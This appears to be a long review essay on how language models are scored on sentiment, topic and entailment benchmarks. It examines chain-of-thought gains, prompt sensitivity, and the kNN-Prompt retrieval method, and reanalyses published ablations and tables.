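Models may sometimes rely on facts because they misunderstand the question. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten models to confirm what a person believes, including beliefs that are false. In about 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true, which has no bearing on whether the person believes it. Telling the models not to fact-check improved the accuracy of all ten on false claims. A similar instruction had barely helped GPT-3.5 in 2023. The difference may be because newer models follow instructions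 better, or because a question about belief is easier to clarify than one about entailment.

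## Does step-by-step reasoning raise scores on these tasks?

Researchers can also test whether a task requires reasoning by using chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This should raise the score if the task needs several steps of inference, but make little difference if a pattern in the text is enough.

The test relies on the fact that a language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much processing it can do before it produces each token. Nwadike and colleagues point out that written steps let the model record a partial result and build on it. A model that has to price 17 tickets at £23 each with 10% off can write "17 × 23 = 391", and then it only has to subtract £39.10. Classifying the sentiment of "Not a bad film" involves hardly any partial results to write down.

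### Large gains on mathematics, small ones on most other tasks

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the other eleven categories, which include text classification and entailment, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. One of the few large gains there was on the CommitmentBank, the source of CB.

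Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. None of these was a sentiment, topic or ordinary entailment dataset. The last column of the table gives the gain as a share of the errors the models made when answering directly.

| Kind of task | Direct answer | With written steps | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 36% |
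| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 20% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 16% |
| Everyday-language reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 5% |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 4% |

These results fit poorly with Geng and colleagues' division of tasks, which groups commonsense and multi-document questions with arithmetic. Written steps hardly help on commonsense questions, and Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts. If tasks were grouped by whether written steps help, both kinds of question would belong with sentiment.

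Sprague and colleagues argue that written steps mainly help a model carry out and keep track of a calculation. Combining two facts takes more than one step, but each step is easy. The test therefore detects long computations better than it detects reasoning in the broad sense used here.

### Sentiment

In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested five large models on SST-2 and AG News. With the direct prompt, the models had to give exactly one label from a list. The step-by-step prompt added "Let's think step by step", and a long version raised the output limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The developers of all five models have since released stronger ones.

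| Model | SST-2, direct | SST-2, steps | SST-2, long | AG News, direct | AG News, steps | AG News, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.3% | 84.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.6% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 87.8% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 94.7% | 93.7% | 93.9% | 84.9% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 94.8% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 87.9% | 88.7% | 88.3% |

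Writing out reasoning steps made little difference on SST-2. GPT-5.2 improved the most, classifying about ten more of the 872 sentences correctly, while Kimi K2 classified about eight fewer correctly.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested seven smaller models with their built-in reasoning on and off. Without examples in the prompt, reasoning raised the average F1 by 0.5 points on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 0.5 on five-level product ratings and 4.3 on classifying text by 27 emotions. Results on the product ratings varied widely by model. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, rose from 66.1% to 78.3%, while IBM's small Granite 3.3-2B fell from 74.1% to 63.9%.

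Switching reasoning on within one model improved scores in 9 of 14 comparisons on film reviews. Huang and Wang nevertheless conclude that reasoning often harms simple sentiment classification, by up to 19.9 points. That figure compares two different models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the gap disappeared when the prompt included examples. Their more useful observation is that, in a clearly positive review, a reasoning model sometimes focused on a minor flaw, such as a weak subplot, and chose the wrong label.

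Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores most clearly on financial news. In *Reasoning or Overthinking*, Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025) tested models on 4,845 sentences that people with financial knowledge had labelled positive, neutral or negative. On the sentences where all annotators agreed, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.895 when it answered directly, 0.841 after a short explanation and 0.866 after a long one. GPT-4.1 scored 0.890, 0.776 and 0.799 under the same three conditions.

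Over the whole dataset, short explanations lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.5% to 67.2%. It became slightly better at recognising positive sentences but labelled many more neutral ones as positive or negative. Faulty reasoning steps can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4.1 also dropped to 0.830 on the unanimous sentences when it gave the label first and explained it afterwards. Asking for an explanation seems to have been enough to change which sentences it classed as neutral.

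Vamvourellis and Mehta also found lower scores where the models wrote more, and took this as a sign of overthinking. Harder sentences may have led to both the longer answers and the lower scores.

The effect of reasoning can differ between labels for the same kind of text. In *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark of persuasion scenarios, reasoning raised the largest Qwen-3.5 model's accuracy on emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but lowered a smaller version's accuracy on intentions from 73.75% to 66.5%. *PerSo* attributes the gain to the subtle, implicit cues that emotion labels depend on.

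### Topic

Step-by-step reasoning had a less consistent effect on AG News. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 4.2 points with long reasoning, while GPT-5.2 lost 1.3 points with short reasoning. Guo and colleagues list 7,600 test items, but their scores and token counts are consistent with a sample of 500. If they tested only 500, these changes amount to about 21 and 6 items.

Four smaller models gained between 0.9 and 5.7 points from the step-by-step prompt. Among the five large models, those that scored lowest when answering directly mostly gained the most, and all five scored between 85% and 88% with long reasoning. None matched the 92% of the word-sequence classifiers, which had learned from labelled news how this dataset separates topics.

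More elaborate reasoning could lower scores substantially. In tree-of-thought prompting, a model explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the one it rates highest. This lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score to 64.2% on AG News and GPT-4o mini's from 83.1% to 49.2%.

### Entailment

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people. They compared the answer each model favoured before it wrote anything with the one it favoured after reasoning. On SNLI, all seven improved, and their average accuracy rose from 66.0% to 76.7%. On MultiNLI, the average rose only from 64.5% to 64.9%, and five of the seven got worse. Qwen3-30B fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 43.7% to 67.2%.

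Some of the gains may only reflect a weak baseline, because these models were trained to reason before answering and might give better immediate answers if trained to do so. The losses are also hard to interpret, because accuracy counts only the majority label as correct. If 55 people choose "neutral" and 45 choose "entailment", a model that answers "entailment" is marked wrong, although nearly half of the readers agree with it. On MultiNLI, Qwen3-30B's probabilities moved closer to the human split with reasoning, even though its accuracy fell.

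Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that other models had written. The choice of text explained about 99% of the variation in final accuracy, but only 44% on SNLI when the last tenth of the text was missing. The ending usually states a conclusion, so the model reading it may have done little more than copy that conclusion, without using the steps before it.

There is little evidence that step-by-step reasoning raises scores on the suite's own entailment datasets. Scores on CB rose in the papers that Sprague and colleagues collected. For RTE, the closest comparison is between different models in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, where Qwen3.8-27B scored 91.3% without written steps and Grok 4.7 scored 88.8% with them.

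### What a small gain can hide

A small gain from step-by-step reasoning may mean that the model also reasoned when it was supposed to answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct-answer condition. They then told 29 models to give only the final answer and show no working, and about a third of the replies were still longer than 16 tokens.

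To prevent this, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model add no more than 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over the answers it gave on request, but 16.0 over these forced answers. If a share w of the requested answers already contains reasoning, the measured gain should shrink to roughly

(1 − w) × the gain over forced answers.

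Qwen4-Max wrote long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 observed.

Ariel and colleagues did not test sentiment or topic classification, but the same problem probably affects Gemini 2.5 Flash in the table above. Guo and colleagues' efficiency figures imply that it used about 375 tokens per SST-2 sentence under the direct prompt, including the prompt, compared with about 60 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A label takes only a few tokens, so Gemini was probably already reasoning under the direct prompt, which makes its flat scores weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. Sprague and colleagues' own experiments are less likely to have this problem, because the researchers checked that direct answers appeared early in the output.

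Scores may also be too close to 100% to rise much. A model that gets 98.2% on film reviews can gain at most 1.8 points, and some of its remaining errors may come from wrong labels. Comparing the share of errors removed partly corrects for this. Long reasoning removed about 8% of the errors on both SST-2 and AG News, averaged over Guo and colleagues' five models, compared with 36% for mathematics. Limited room for improvement therefore does not fully explain the small gains. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ.

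Scoring models against subjective labels can penalise good reasoning. When a company reported that sales had risen by 1%, annotators generally called the news positive. Models that reasoned at length sometimes called it neutral because such a small rise may not matter. Vamvourellis and Mehta accept that the neutral answer is economically sound, but it is scored as an error.

A model may also make the inference without writing it down. "Loss" and "smaller" both look unfavourable in financial news, yet "a smaller loss" is an improvement. FinBERT, a small model fine-tuned on financial text, misclassified such phrases, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini classified them correctly with every prompt, including the direct one. Nwadike and colleagues accept that a network can carry out a fixed sequence of operations in one pass. The Time Warner item, which requires a model to detect that the hypothesis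 drops "media and Internet", may need only such a sequence.

This capacity runs out when a sentence requires too much tracking. In "The dog the cat the boy owned chased barked", a reader has to match three nouns with three verbs. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on nested sentences of this kind. At complexity level 6, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on hard questions about implausible sentences by 45.2 points. Written steps can therefore help greatly with language tasks, but few film reviews contain sentences like these.

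### What else can produce a gain

Writing out steps may help a model interpret the labels, even when the text requires little inference. For example, a model asked whether "Great, another Monday" is sarcastic may first define "sarcastic", which could make it less likely to apply the label too freely.

Guo and colleagues' results on sarcastic tweets fit this explanation. Under the direct prompt, Qwen3-8B classified 32.1% of these tweets correctly and Gemma-3-4B 28.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Step-by-step prompting raised their accuracy to 58.6% and 50.1%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 77.5% to 56.2% and GPT-4o mini's stayed near 56%. Since all four models finished between 50% and 59%, the prompt may have mainly changed how readily they labelled a tweet sarcastic.

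The evidence that reasoning helps with sarcasm is stronger for larger models. With long reasoning, Kimi K2 rose from 61.4% to 77.2% and GPT-5.2 from 82.8% to 86.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max each lost about a point.

### Stored patterns inside written steps

Text that looks like reasoning can itself follow familiar wording. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for this in OLMo 2, whose training data researchers can search. At each point in the reasoning, they took the model's 20 most likely next tokens, x₁ to x₂₀, and calculated

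local score = ρ(P(xᵢ | context), f(w, xᵢ)).

P is the model's probability for a token, w is the words just before it, and f is how often the token follows w in the training data. The rank correlation ρ is close to 1 if the model prefers the tokens that most often follow w. Two similar scores measure how often the candidate tokens occur in the training data alongside important words from the question or from earlier in the answer.

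In one example, OLMo 2 had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It went through the items one by one but then wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training data, and the token "5" had a local score of 0.81, against 0.24 and 0.03 for the other two scores. The model seems to have completed a familiar phrase instead of using its own count. Across the tasks, the local score was the highest of the three for up to 67% of wrong tokens.

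Li and colleagues call this memorisation, but their scores measure how common the wording is in the training data, not whether the model recalled a particular text. The scores are also correlations, and picking the highest of the three always attributes an error to some source. The study covered arithmetic, counting and capitalisation, so we don't know how often the same thing happens when a model explains a sentiment label.

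Written steps can also interfere with an answer that a model already has in memory. When Li and colleagues asked OLMo 2 to capitalise book titles, it got 87.5% right when it answered directly but 26.7% when it wrote out steps. They suggest that the model could recall well-known titles whole, and that working through them gave it more chances to make mistakes. When they asked for an unusual style, with a capital on the last word, written steps raised accuracy from 47.8% to 53.1%.

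## How is a retrieval-augmented model scored on a classification task?

A language model that retrieves passages from a store of text outputs probabilities for the next word, but a classification benchmark is scored on labels, so researchers need a rule for converting the probabilities into labels. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on the nine datasets, changing that rule raised scores far more than adding the stored text did.

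### From stored text to a next-word probability

Their method builds on the kNN-LM (kNN stands for "k nearest neighbours"), which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*. To build the datastore, an ordinary language model reads a body of text once. At each position, it converts the preceding words, called the context, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The program stores this vector with the word that came next. For example, "The acting was superb" yields an entry that pairs the vector for "The acting was" with "superb", and similar entries for its earlier words. A text of 103 million tokens yields 103 million entries, and the language model needs no further training.

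To predict the next word of a new text, the program computes the vector for that text and finds the k stored vectors closest to it. Each of these neighbours gets the weight exp(−d/t), where d is its distance from the new vector and t is a setting called the temperature. The program adds up the weights of neighbours that have the same next word, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives a probability P_kNN for each retrieved word, and zero for every other word. Finally, the program mixes these probabilities with the language model's own:

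P(w) = λP_kNN(w) + (1 − λ)P_LM(w).

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the neighbours count. Khandelwal and colleagues used no temperature, which is equivalent to t = 1. Shi and colleagues added one and used t = 3, λ = 0.3 and k = 1,024.

Suppose that the text is "Not a bad film. It was", that k is only 3, and that the program finds these invented neighbours.

| Stored context | Next word | Distance | exp(−d/3) | P_kNN |
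|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from a bad movie. It was | good | 3 | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| Not the worst film this year. It was | great | 6 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| Such a bad film. It was | terrible | 9 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

The weights add up to 0.553, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. If the language model alone gives "great" a probability of 0.020 and "terrible" 0.030, the mixed probabilities are

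- great: 0.3 × 0.245 + 0.7 × 0.020 = 0.087
- terrible: 0.3 × 0.090 + 0.7 × 0.030 = 0.048

The language model alone scored "terrible" higher, but adding the neighbours reversed the ranking. The neighbours' weights also depend on the temperature t. With t = 1, the nearest neighbour would get 95% of the weight and the other two would share the remaining 5%.

Khandelwal and colleagues judged the method by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 16 equally likely words. On Wikipedia articles, adding a datastore lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the datastore held only text the model had already trained on. The method helped most with rare patterns such as names, facts and sentences that nearly duplicated a stored one.

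They also tested whether a model could get the same benefit by memorising the text in its weights. They trained a second model until it predicted every word of its training text perfectly, then mixed its probabilities with those of the original. This improved perplexity on new text by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. Looking up similar stored examples therefore helped more than memorising the text in the weights, at least for predicting Wikipedia.

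### Turning the next word into a label

To use a language model as a classifier, researchers choose a label word for each class and write a prompt that one of these words could complete, as "great" or "terrible" completes "It was" after a review. For RTE, Shi and colleagues' prompt gives the premise and the hypothesis, then ends with "true or false? answer:", and the label words are "true" and "false". The program picks the label word with the higher probability, so the model never has to generate an answer.

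Retrieval fits this procedure badly because a neighbour adds to a label's score only if it continues with that label word. If the three neighbours in the example had continued with "fun", "slow" and "over", P_kNN would be zero for both label words. Each would keep 70% of its original probability, which leaves 0.014 for "great" and 0.021 for "terrible", so the answer would be the same as without retrieval, even though "fun" suggests praise.

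Shi and colleagues found that the neighbours gave a label word nonzero probability less than half the time (they report both 44.2% and 45.8%). Adding retrieval to GPT-2 large raised its average accuracy over the nine datasets only from 56.2% to 56.6%.

Retrieval didn't change the score on RTE, CB or HYP. The prompts for these datasets all end with a question and "answer:". This format must be rare in the datastore's reviews, news and encyclopaedia articles, so the neighbours probably almost never continued with "true" or "partisan". If so, the result reflects the prompt format, and we can't infer from it that retrieval is useless for entailment because entailment requires reasoning.

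### More label words and a baseline

Shi and colleagues' method, kNN-Prompt, makes two changes to the scoring. The first gives each class a set of label words, which they call a fuzzy verbalizer. The set contains the original label word, the five words most similar to it in a standard set of word vectors, and synonyms from ConceptNet, a database of word relations. For example, the set for "great" includes "good", "perfect" and "phenomenal". The method then adds up the probabilities of all the words in a set. In the worked example, if the language model alone gives "good" a probability of 0.030, its mixed probability is 0.221, and adding it raises the positive total from 0.087 to 0.308.

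The automatic sets are imperfect. The one for "terrible" includes "plain" and "upset", and the one for "sports" includes "play". But with these sets, a label received some probability from the neighbours in 78% of cases, more than without them.

The second change corrects for how common a label word is in the first place. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) explain the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the options are "U.S. of A." and "Canada", it prefers "Canada", because few people write "U.S. of A." and the more usual names for the country take most of the probability. Their remedy, domain-conditional PMI (pointwise mutual information), divides each probability by a baseline:

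score(w) = P(w | full prompt) / P(w | end of the prompt alone).

For film reviews, the baseline is the probability of the word after "It was" with no review before it. Suppose this is 0.020 for "great" and 0.002 for "terrible". After "A dull film. It was", the model gives "great" 0.012 and "terrible" 0.008. The raw probabilities favour "great", so the program would label the review positive. Relative to the baseline, the review made "great" less likely (a ratio of 0.6) and "terrible" more likely (a ratio of 4), so scoring by the ratio makes the label negative. kNN-Prompt sums this ratio over every word in a label's set.

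Holtzman and colleagues report that the correction raised GPT-3's score on SST-2 from 54.5% to 80.0% for a version with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and from 63.6% to 71.4% for the largest version. The correction did not change the models' weights, so the information about sentiment was already in their probabilities. The smaller model's raw score of 54.5% was hardly above chance and greatly understated how well it could tell praise from complaint.

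The correction could lower accuracy on other datasets. The 6.7-billion version fell from 64.2% to 57.4% on AG News and from 55.2% to 48.7% on RTE. Holtzman and colleagues also tried choosing the label by the baseline alone, without the test item. On CB, this scored 8.9% with every version of GPT-3, or 5 items out of 56. Exactly 5 items are neutral, so without a passage the models favoured neutral, the label that is right least often.

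### How much of the gain comes from retrieval

kNN-Prompt raised GPT-2 large's average accuracy from 56.2% to 69.6%. Shi and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that leaves out parts of a method to see how much each contributes. The table gives their averages over the nine datasets for every combination.

| Scoring rule | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
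| One label word per class, raw probability | 56.2% | 56.6% | +0.4 |
| Sets of label words | 63.4% | 66.5% | +3.1 |
| Division by the baseline | 65.0% | 64.2% | −0.8 |
| Both changes | 67.1% | 69.6% | +2.5 |

Without a datastore, the two scoring changes account for 10.9 of the 13.4 points. Retrieval adds 0.4 points on its own and 2.5 on top of both changes, so its contribution depends on the order in which we add the parts. Averaged over all six orders, it is 1.35 points, about a tenth of the total.

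Retrieval even lowered the average when the program divided by the baseline but used only one label word per class. Shi and colleagues suggest that competition between words with similar meanings is worse among retrieved words. Dividing by the baseline can also magnify the effect of a stray neighbour. Suppose a favourable review gives "great" a probability of 0.040 and "terrible" 0.001, with the same baselines as before. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the label is positive. If retrieval is added with λ = 0.3, and neighbours with 5% of the weight continue with "terrible" and none with "great", the mixed probabilities are 0.028 and 0.0157, which still favour "great". But with the same baselines, the ratios become 1.4 and 7.85, and the label flips to negative. With a set of words for each class, some neighbours would probably continue with "good" or "perfect" and offset the stray one.

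The averages also conceal large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | GPT-2 large | Retrieval only | Baseline only | kNN-Prompt | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 55.3% | 55.4% | 76.5% | 84.2% | 28.9 |
| RT | 53.0% | 54.5% | 74.1% | 80.6% | 27.6 |
| MR | 54.6% | 56.4% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 23.6 |
| CR | 66.2% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 84.3% | 18.1 |
| AG News | 67.4% | 67.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 11.4 |
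| CB | 48.2% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 5.3 |
| RTE | 53.1% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 55.6% | 2.5 |
| HYP | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 60.0% | 1.5 |
| Yahoo Answers | 49.7% | 49.5% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 1.3 |

Two thirds of the total gain comes from SST-2, RT and MR, which draw on the same pool of film-review sentences. On these, the language model alone was close to chance, and dividing by the baseline raised its score by about 20 points. The average gain on the five datasets that aren't reviews was 4.4 points, and the 5.3-point gain on CB is a difference of three items. AG News is the only one of the five with a large gain. That gain must come from the sets of label words, the datastore or both, but Shi and colleagues don't give the full ablation for individual datasets.

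Most of kNN-Prompt's advantage disappeared when Shi and colleagues put four labelled examples before each test item, which they tried on three of the datasets. On MR, GPT-2 large then scored 78.2% with raw probabilities and no retrieval, the same as kNN-Prompt had scored without examples. Adding kNN-Prompt raised this to 79.4%, a gain smaller than the variation between different sets of examples. On CR, the advantage of kNN-Prompt shrank from 18.1 points to 1.0. Four reviews can teach a model very little about films or products, but they show it which words to answer with. Much of the original gain therefore seems to have come from fixing a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the label words.

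### A datastore close to the test domains

Shi and colleagues put together a datastore that they considered broadly relevant to the tasks.

| Source | Tokens | Share | Closest test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-NEWS (news articles) | 324 million | 70% | AG News, HYP |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 114 million | 25% | none in particular |
| Amazon reviews | 19 million | 4% | CR |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 8 million | 2% | SST-2, MR, RT |

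Such text can help a model simply by showing how people write reviews. Khandelwal and colleagues had already shown that this effect can be strong. Their model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which fell to 20.47 with a datastore of other books. A model trained on books reached 11.89. The best value of λ, the weight on retrieved neighbours, was 0.65 for this change of domain and 0.25 when the datastore matched the training text, so neighbours should get more weight when the domain is unfamiliar to the model.

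To test adaptation on the classification tasks, Shi and colleagues compared kNN-Prompt with ordinary further training. They gave GPT-2 large one training pass over Amazon reviews for CR, news for HYP, or IMDB reviews for MR, then scored it with the baseline correction and no retrieval.

| Method | CR | HYP | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline correction only | 82.8% | 58.5% | 74.6% |
| Further training, baseline correction | 84.1% | 61.1% | 77.8% |
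| kNN-Prompt | 84.3% | 60.0% | 78.2% |

Further training, which used neither a datastore nor the larger sets of label words, did about as well as kNN-Prompt. Familiarity with the domain could therefore explain any gain from retrieval here.

The last row is probably mislabelled. Shi and colleagues present it as results with a separate datastore for each domain, but its three scores are identical to those with the general datastore, and the paper also reports that domain-specific text always did better. In a separate experiment, they varied the amount of text. On CR, 6 million tokens of Amazon reviews beat the entire general datastore of 465 million. For a given number of tokens, the best source was the task's own training texts with the labels removed. The model can't have looked up the answers in those texts, but they closely matched the vocabulary and style of the test items.

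### Memory, adaptation or calibration

A gain from kNN-Prompt could reflect memory of relevant text, adaptation to a domain, or better calibration of the label words, so that their scores no longer favour one class regardless of the input. In the ablation, most of the gain comes from calibration. The contents of the neighbours can help explain the 2.5 points that retrieval adds at the end.

Shi and colleagues print two neighbours for the headline about the PSP launch, which GPT-2 large had classed as sports. One is a Wikipedia passage about references to a game in "other articles about", followed by "software". The other discusses Sony and Sega and ends by mentioning poor "support for", followed by "hardware". Their distances are 33.5 and 33.7, so they get almost equal weight, and both next words count towards the technology label. Neither passage reports the news in the headline, so the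 model used stored text without recalling the test item. The first passage resembles the headline mainly in mentioning a game and, like the prompt, ending with "about".

In film reviews, a stored passage can work much like a labelled example. In Shi and colleagues' illustration of the method, one entry pairs the context "Watching this movie makes me feel dumb. It is" with the next word "terrible", so the reviewer has in effect supplied the label. *Don't Prompt, Search!* (2022) reports that simple search patterns can extract task-relevant examples from the text on which language models train, and suggests that this partly explains why prompting works. A model without a datastore may therefore also owe some of its accuracy to such text, so the difference in accuracy between it and a retrieval-augmented model doesn't measure how much either relies on memory.

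The accuracy of kNN-Prompt mostly kept rising as Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1,024. This suggests that the method pools weak evidence from many loosely similar passages, because a few neighbours should be enough if it worked by finding near-copies of the test items. The method also gained more when a larger model computed the vectors, so the benefit depends on both the datastore's contents and how well the vectors capture similarity.

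Retrieved neighbours alone were poor classifiers of film reviews and news, whatever GPT-2 gained from combining them with its own predictions. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) lists scores for GPT-2 with λ effectively set to 1, so that only retrieved words count. It scored 47.1% on SST-2, where chance is 50%, and 29.8% on AG News, where chance is 25%. It did better on CR, at 69.3%.

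Retrieval alone can work if the model is trained for it. Min and colleagues trained RoBERTa further to fill a gap in a sentence with a phrase from a stored text, by giving similar vectors to places where the same phrase would fit. The resulting model, NPM, averaged 76.4% on nine datasets, seven of them from the suite, compared with 72.1% for RoBERTa. In one of their examples, "cheap" means inexpensive in one review and badly made in another. RoBERTa classified both reviews as positive, while NPM retrieved passages that used "cheap" in the matching sense and classified both correctly. The extra training may also have improved the vectors, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the stored text.

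Min and colleagues chose these datasets as tasks that do not necessarily require factual knowledge, and Geng and colleagues later classed many of them as memory-intensive. Both descriptions can be true if "memory" includes stored examples of how people express approval, but a reader who takes "memory-intensive" to mean "dependent on stored facts" would misunderstand the scores.

### How much the wording of the prompt matters

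All of these scores also depend on the prompt. *ICE* (2026), a paper about methods for explaining models' answers, tested GPT-2 with several prompts per task. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 74% over five prompts on SST-2 and from 47% to 73% over three on AG News. On an entailment dataset derived from SNLI, it stayed between 31% and 34%, around the chance level for three labels. Changing the prompt could therefore raise GPT-2's accuracy by more than the 13.4 points it gained from kNN-Prompt, but not on a task where it scored around chance with every prompt.

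The effect isn't limited to GPT-2. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) tests LLaDA, a model that fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right, on Reuters news items that can have several topics. Asking whether the "main topic of article is" a given label, instead of whether the article "expresses" it, raised F1 over all label decisions from 60.6% to 80.5%, with the same label words and no other changes. F1 averaged over topics, which counts rare topics as much as common ones, rose by only 1.6 points, so the better wording must have helped mainly with the common topics.

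Training a model on one fixed prompt does not stop its accuracy from varying with the prompt used in testing. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a single template had an accuracy of 47% to 65%, depending on the test template. A method named PROMPT-TIES narrowed the range to 63–70%.

The accuracy of larger commercial models varies less on easy tasks. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several prompting methods, including some that add examples. On SST-2, accuracy ranged from 85% to 93% for a GPT model and 85% to 95% for a Gemini model. These methods differ in more than wording, so the effect of wording alone may be smaller.

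Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that much of the variation comes from prompts that never state the task. They compared ten minimal prompts per dataset, such as "All in all, the film was", with ten that gave instructions and listed the possible labels. With minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the label words probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the program was choosing between words that the model was very unlikely to produce.

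Retrieval would have an outsized effect on such a prompt. With λ = 0.3 and 1,024 equally weighted neighbours, a single neighbour that continues with a label word adds about 0.0003 to that word's probability, at least thirty times the model's own probability for it, so one stray passage could decide the label. Shi and colleagues' prompts for reviews are less vulnerable to this because "great" naturally follows "It was".

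Instructions helped in most of Pecher and colleagues' experiments, but on AG News the minimal prompts did better. Two labelled examples per class were the most reliable remedy. Correcting the probabilities with an empty input helped almost as much, and combining the two added little. The correction resembles the baseline in kNN-Prompt, which also had little left to correct on MR and CR once the prompt included examples.

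They also trained separate classifiers to read the label from the model's internal state. From the middle layers onwards, these classifiers did well on SST-2 and AG News with either kind of prompt. The internal state can therefore contain the sentiment or topic even when the model scores low with a minimal prompt. But the classifiers learned from labelled data, so their accuracy shows what information is present, not how much of it the model uses when it answers.

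The gain from a scoring rule can depend on the prompt. When Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts on SST-2, dividing by the baseline raised the average accuracy of the 760-million-parameter GPT-2 model from 57.0% to 67.7%. That is about half the 21-point gain that Shi and colleagues found with the same size of model and the prompt "It was". Dividing by the baseline also made accuracy vary more with the wording of the prompt, raising the standard deviation across prompts from 9.2 to 13.4 points.

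Shi and colleagues used one template for each dataset. Their comparisons are fair in that both models received the same prompt, but different prompts might have made the 2.5-point gain from retrieval larger, smaller or negative. *The Wording Effect* (2026) recommends reporting a model's worst and best accuracy over rewordings that keep the meaning, next to the usual score. For a retrieval-augmented model, it would be more useful to measure the difference in accuracy with and without the datastore for each wording, and report the range of those differences.

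## Does retrieval help on these tasks and hurt on reasoning tasks?

Because a datastore lowers a language model's perplexity, some researchers had argued that a model trained on poor or outdated text could compensate by consulting better text when it predicts. But predicting text better doesn't necessarily make a model better at other tasks, so Geng and colleagues tested kNN-LMs on 20 tasks. They concluded that these models "excel at memory-intensive tasks", meaning the nine-dataset suite, but struggle with reasoning. The effects in their tables are much smaller than this wording suggests. With a general datastore, retrieval changed each model's average score by less than one point on either group of tasks.

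### Settings chosen for predicting text

Geng and colleagues tested three language models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with two datastores. Wiki has 610 million tokens and, despite its name, is mostly news. It uses the same mixture of sources that Shi and colleagues put together. Math contains about 3,940 mathematics textbooks, which they added in case Wiki lacked the knowledge that mathematical tasks require.

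They chose the number of neighbours, the temperature and λ (the weight of the neighbours in the final probabilities) to minimise perplexity on text similar to the datastore, then kept these settings for all 20 tasks. λ was 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for the other two models, compared with 0.3 in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, so the neighbours had less influence. For Mistral, a temperature of 10 also reduced the difference in weight between close and distant neighbours.

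On Wikipedia text, the Wiki datastore lowered perplexity from 10.63 to 9.74 for Llama-2, from 9.70 to 9.32 for Llama-3 and from 9.72 to 9.29 for Mistral. The Math datastore raised it for all three. Some of the improvement came from passages that the test documents shared with the Wiki datastore. When Geng and colleagues removed every test document that shared an eight-token sequence with that datastore, the improvement for Llama-2 shrank from 0.89 to 0.18. They write that kNN-LMs still had lower perplexity after this step, but in their table retrieval raised Mistral's slightly, from 12.58 to 12.72.

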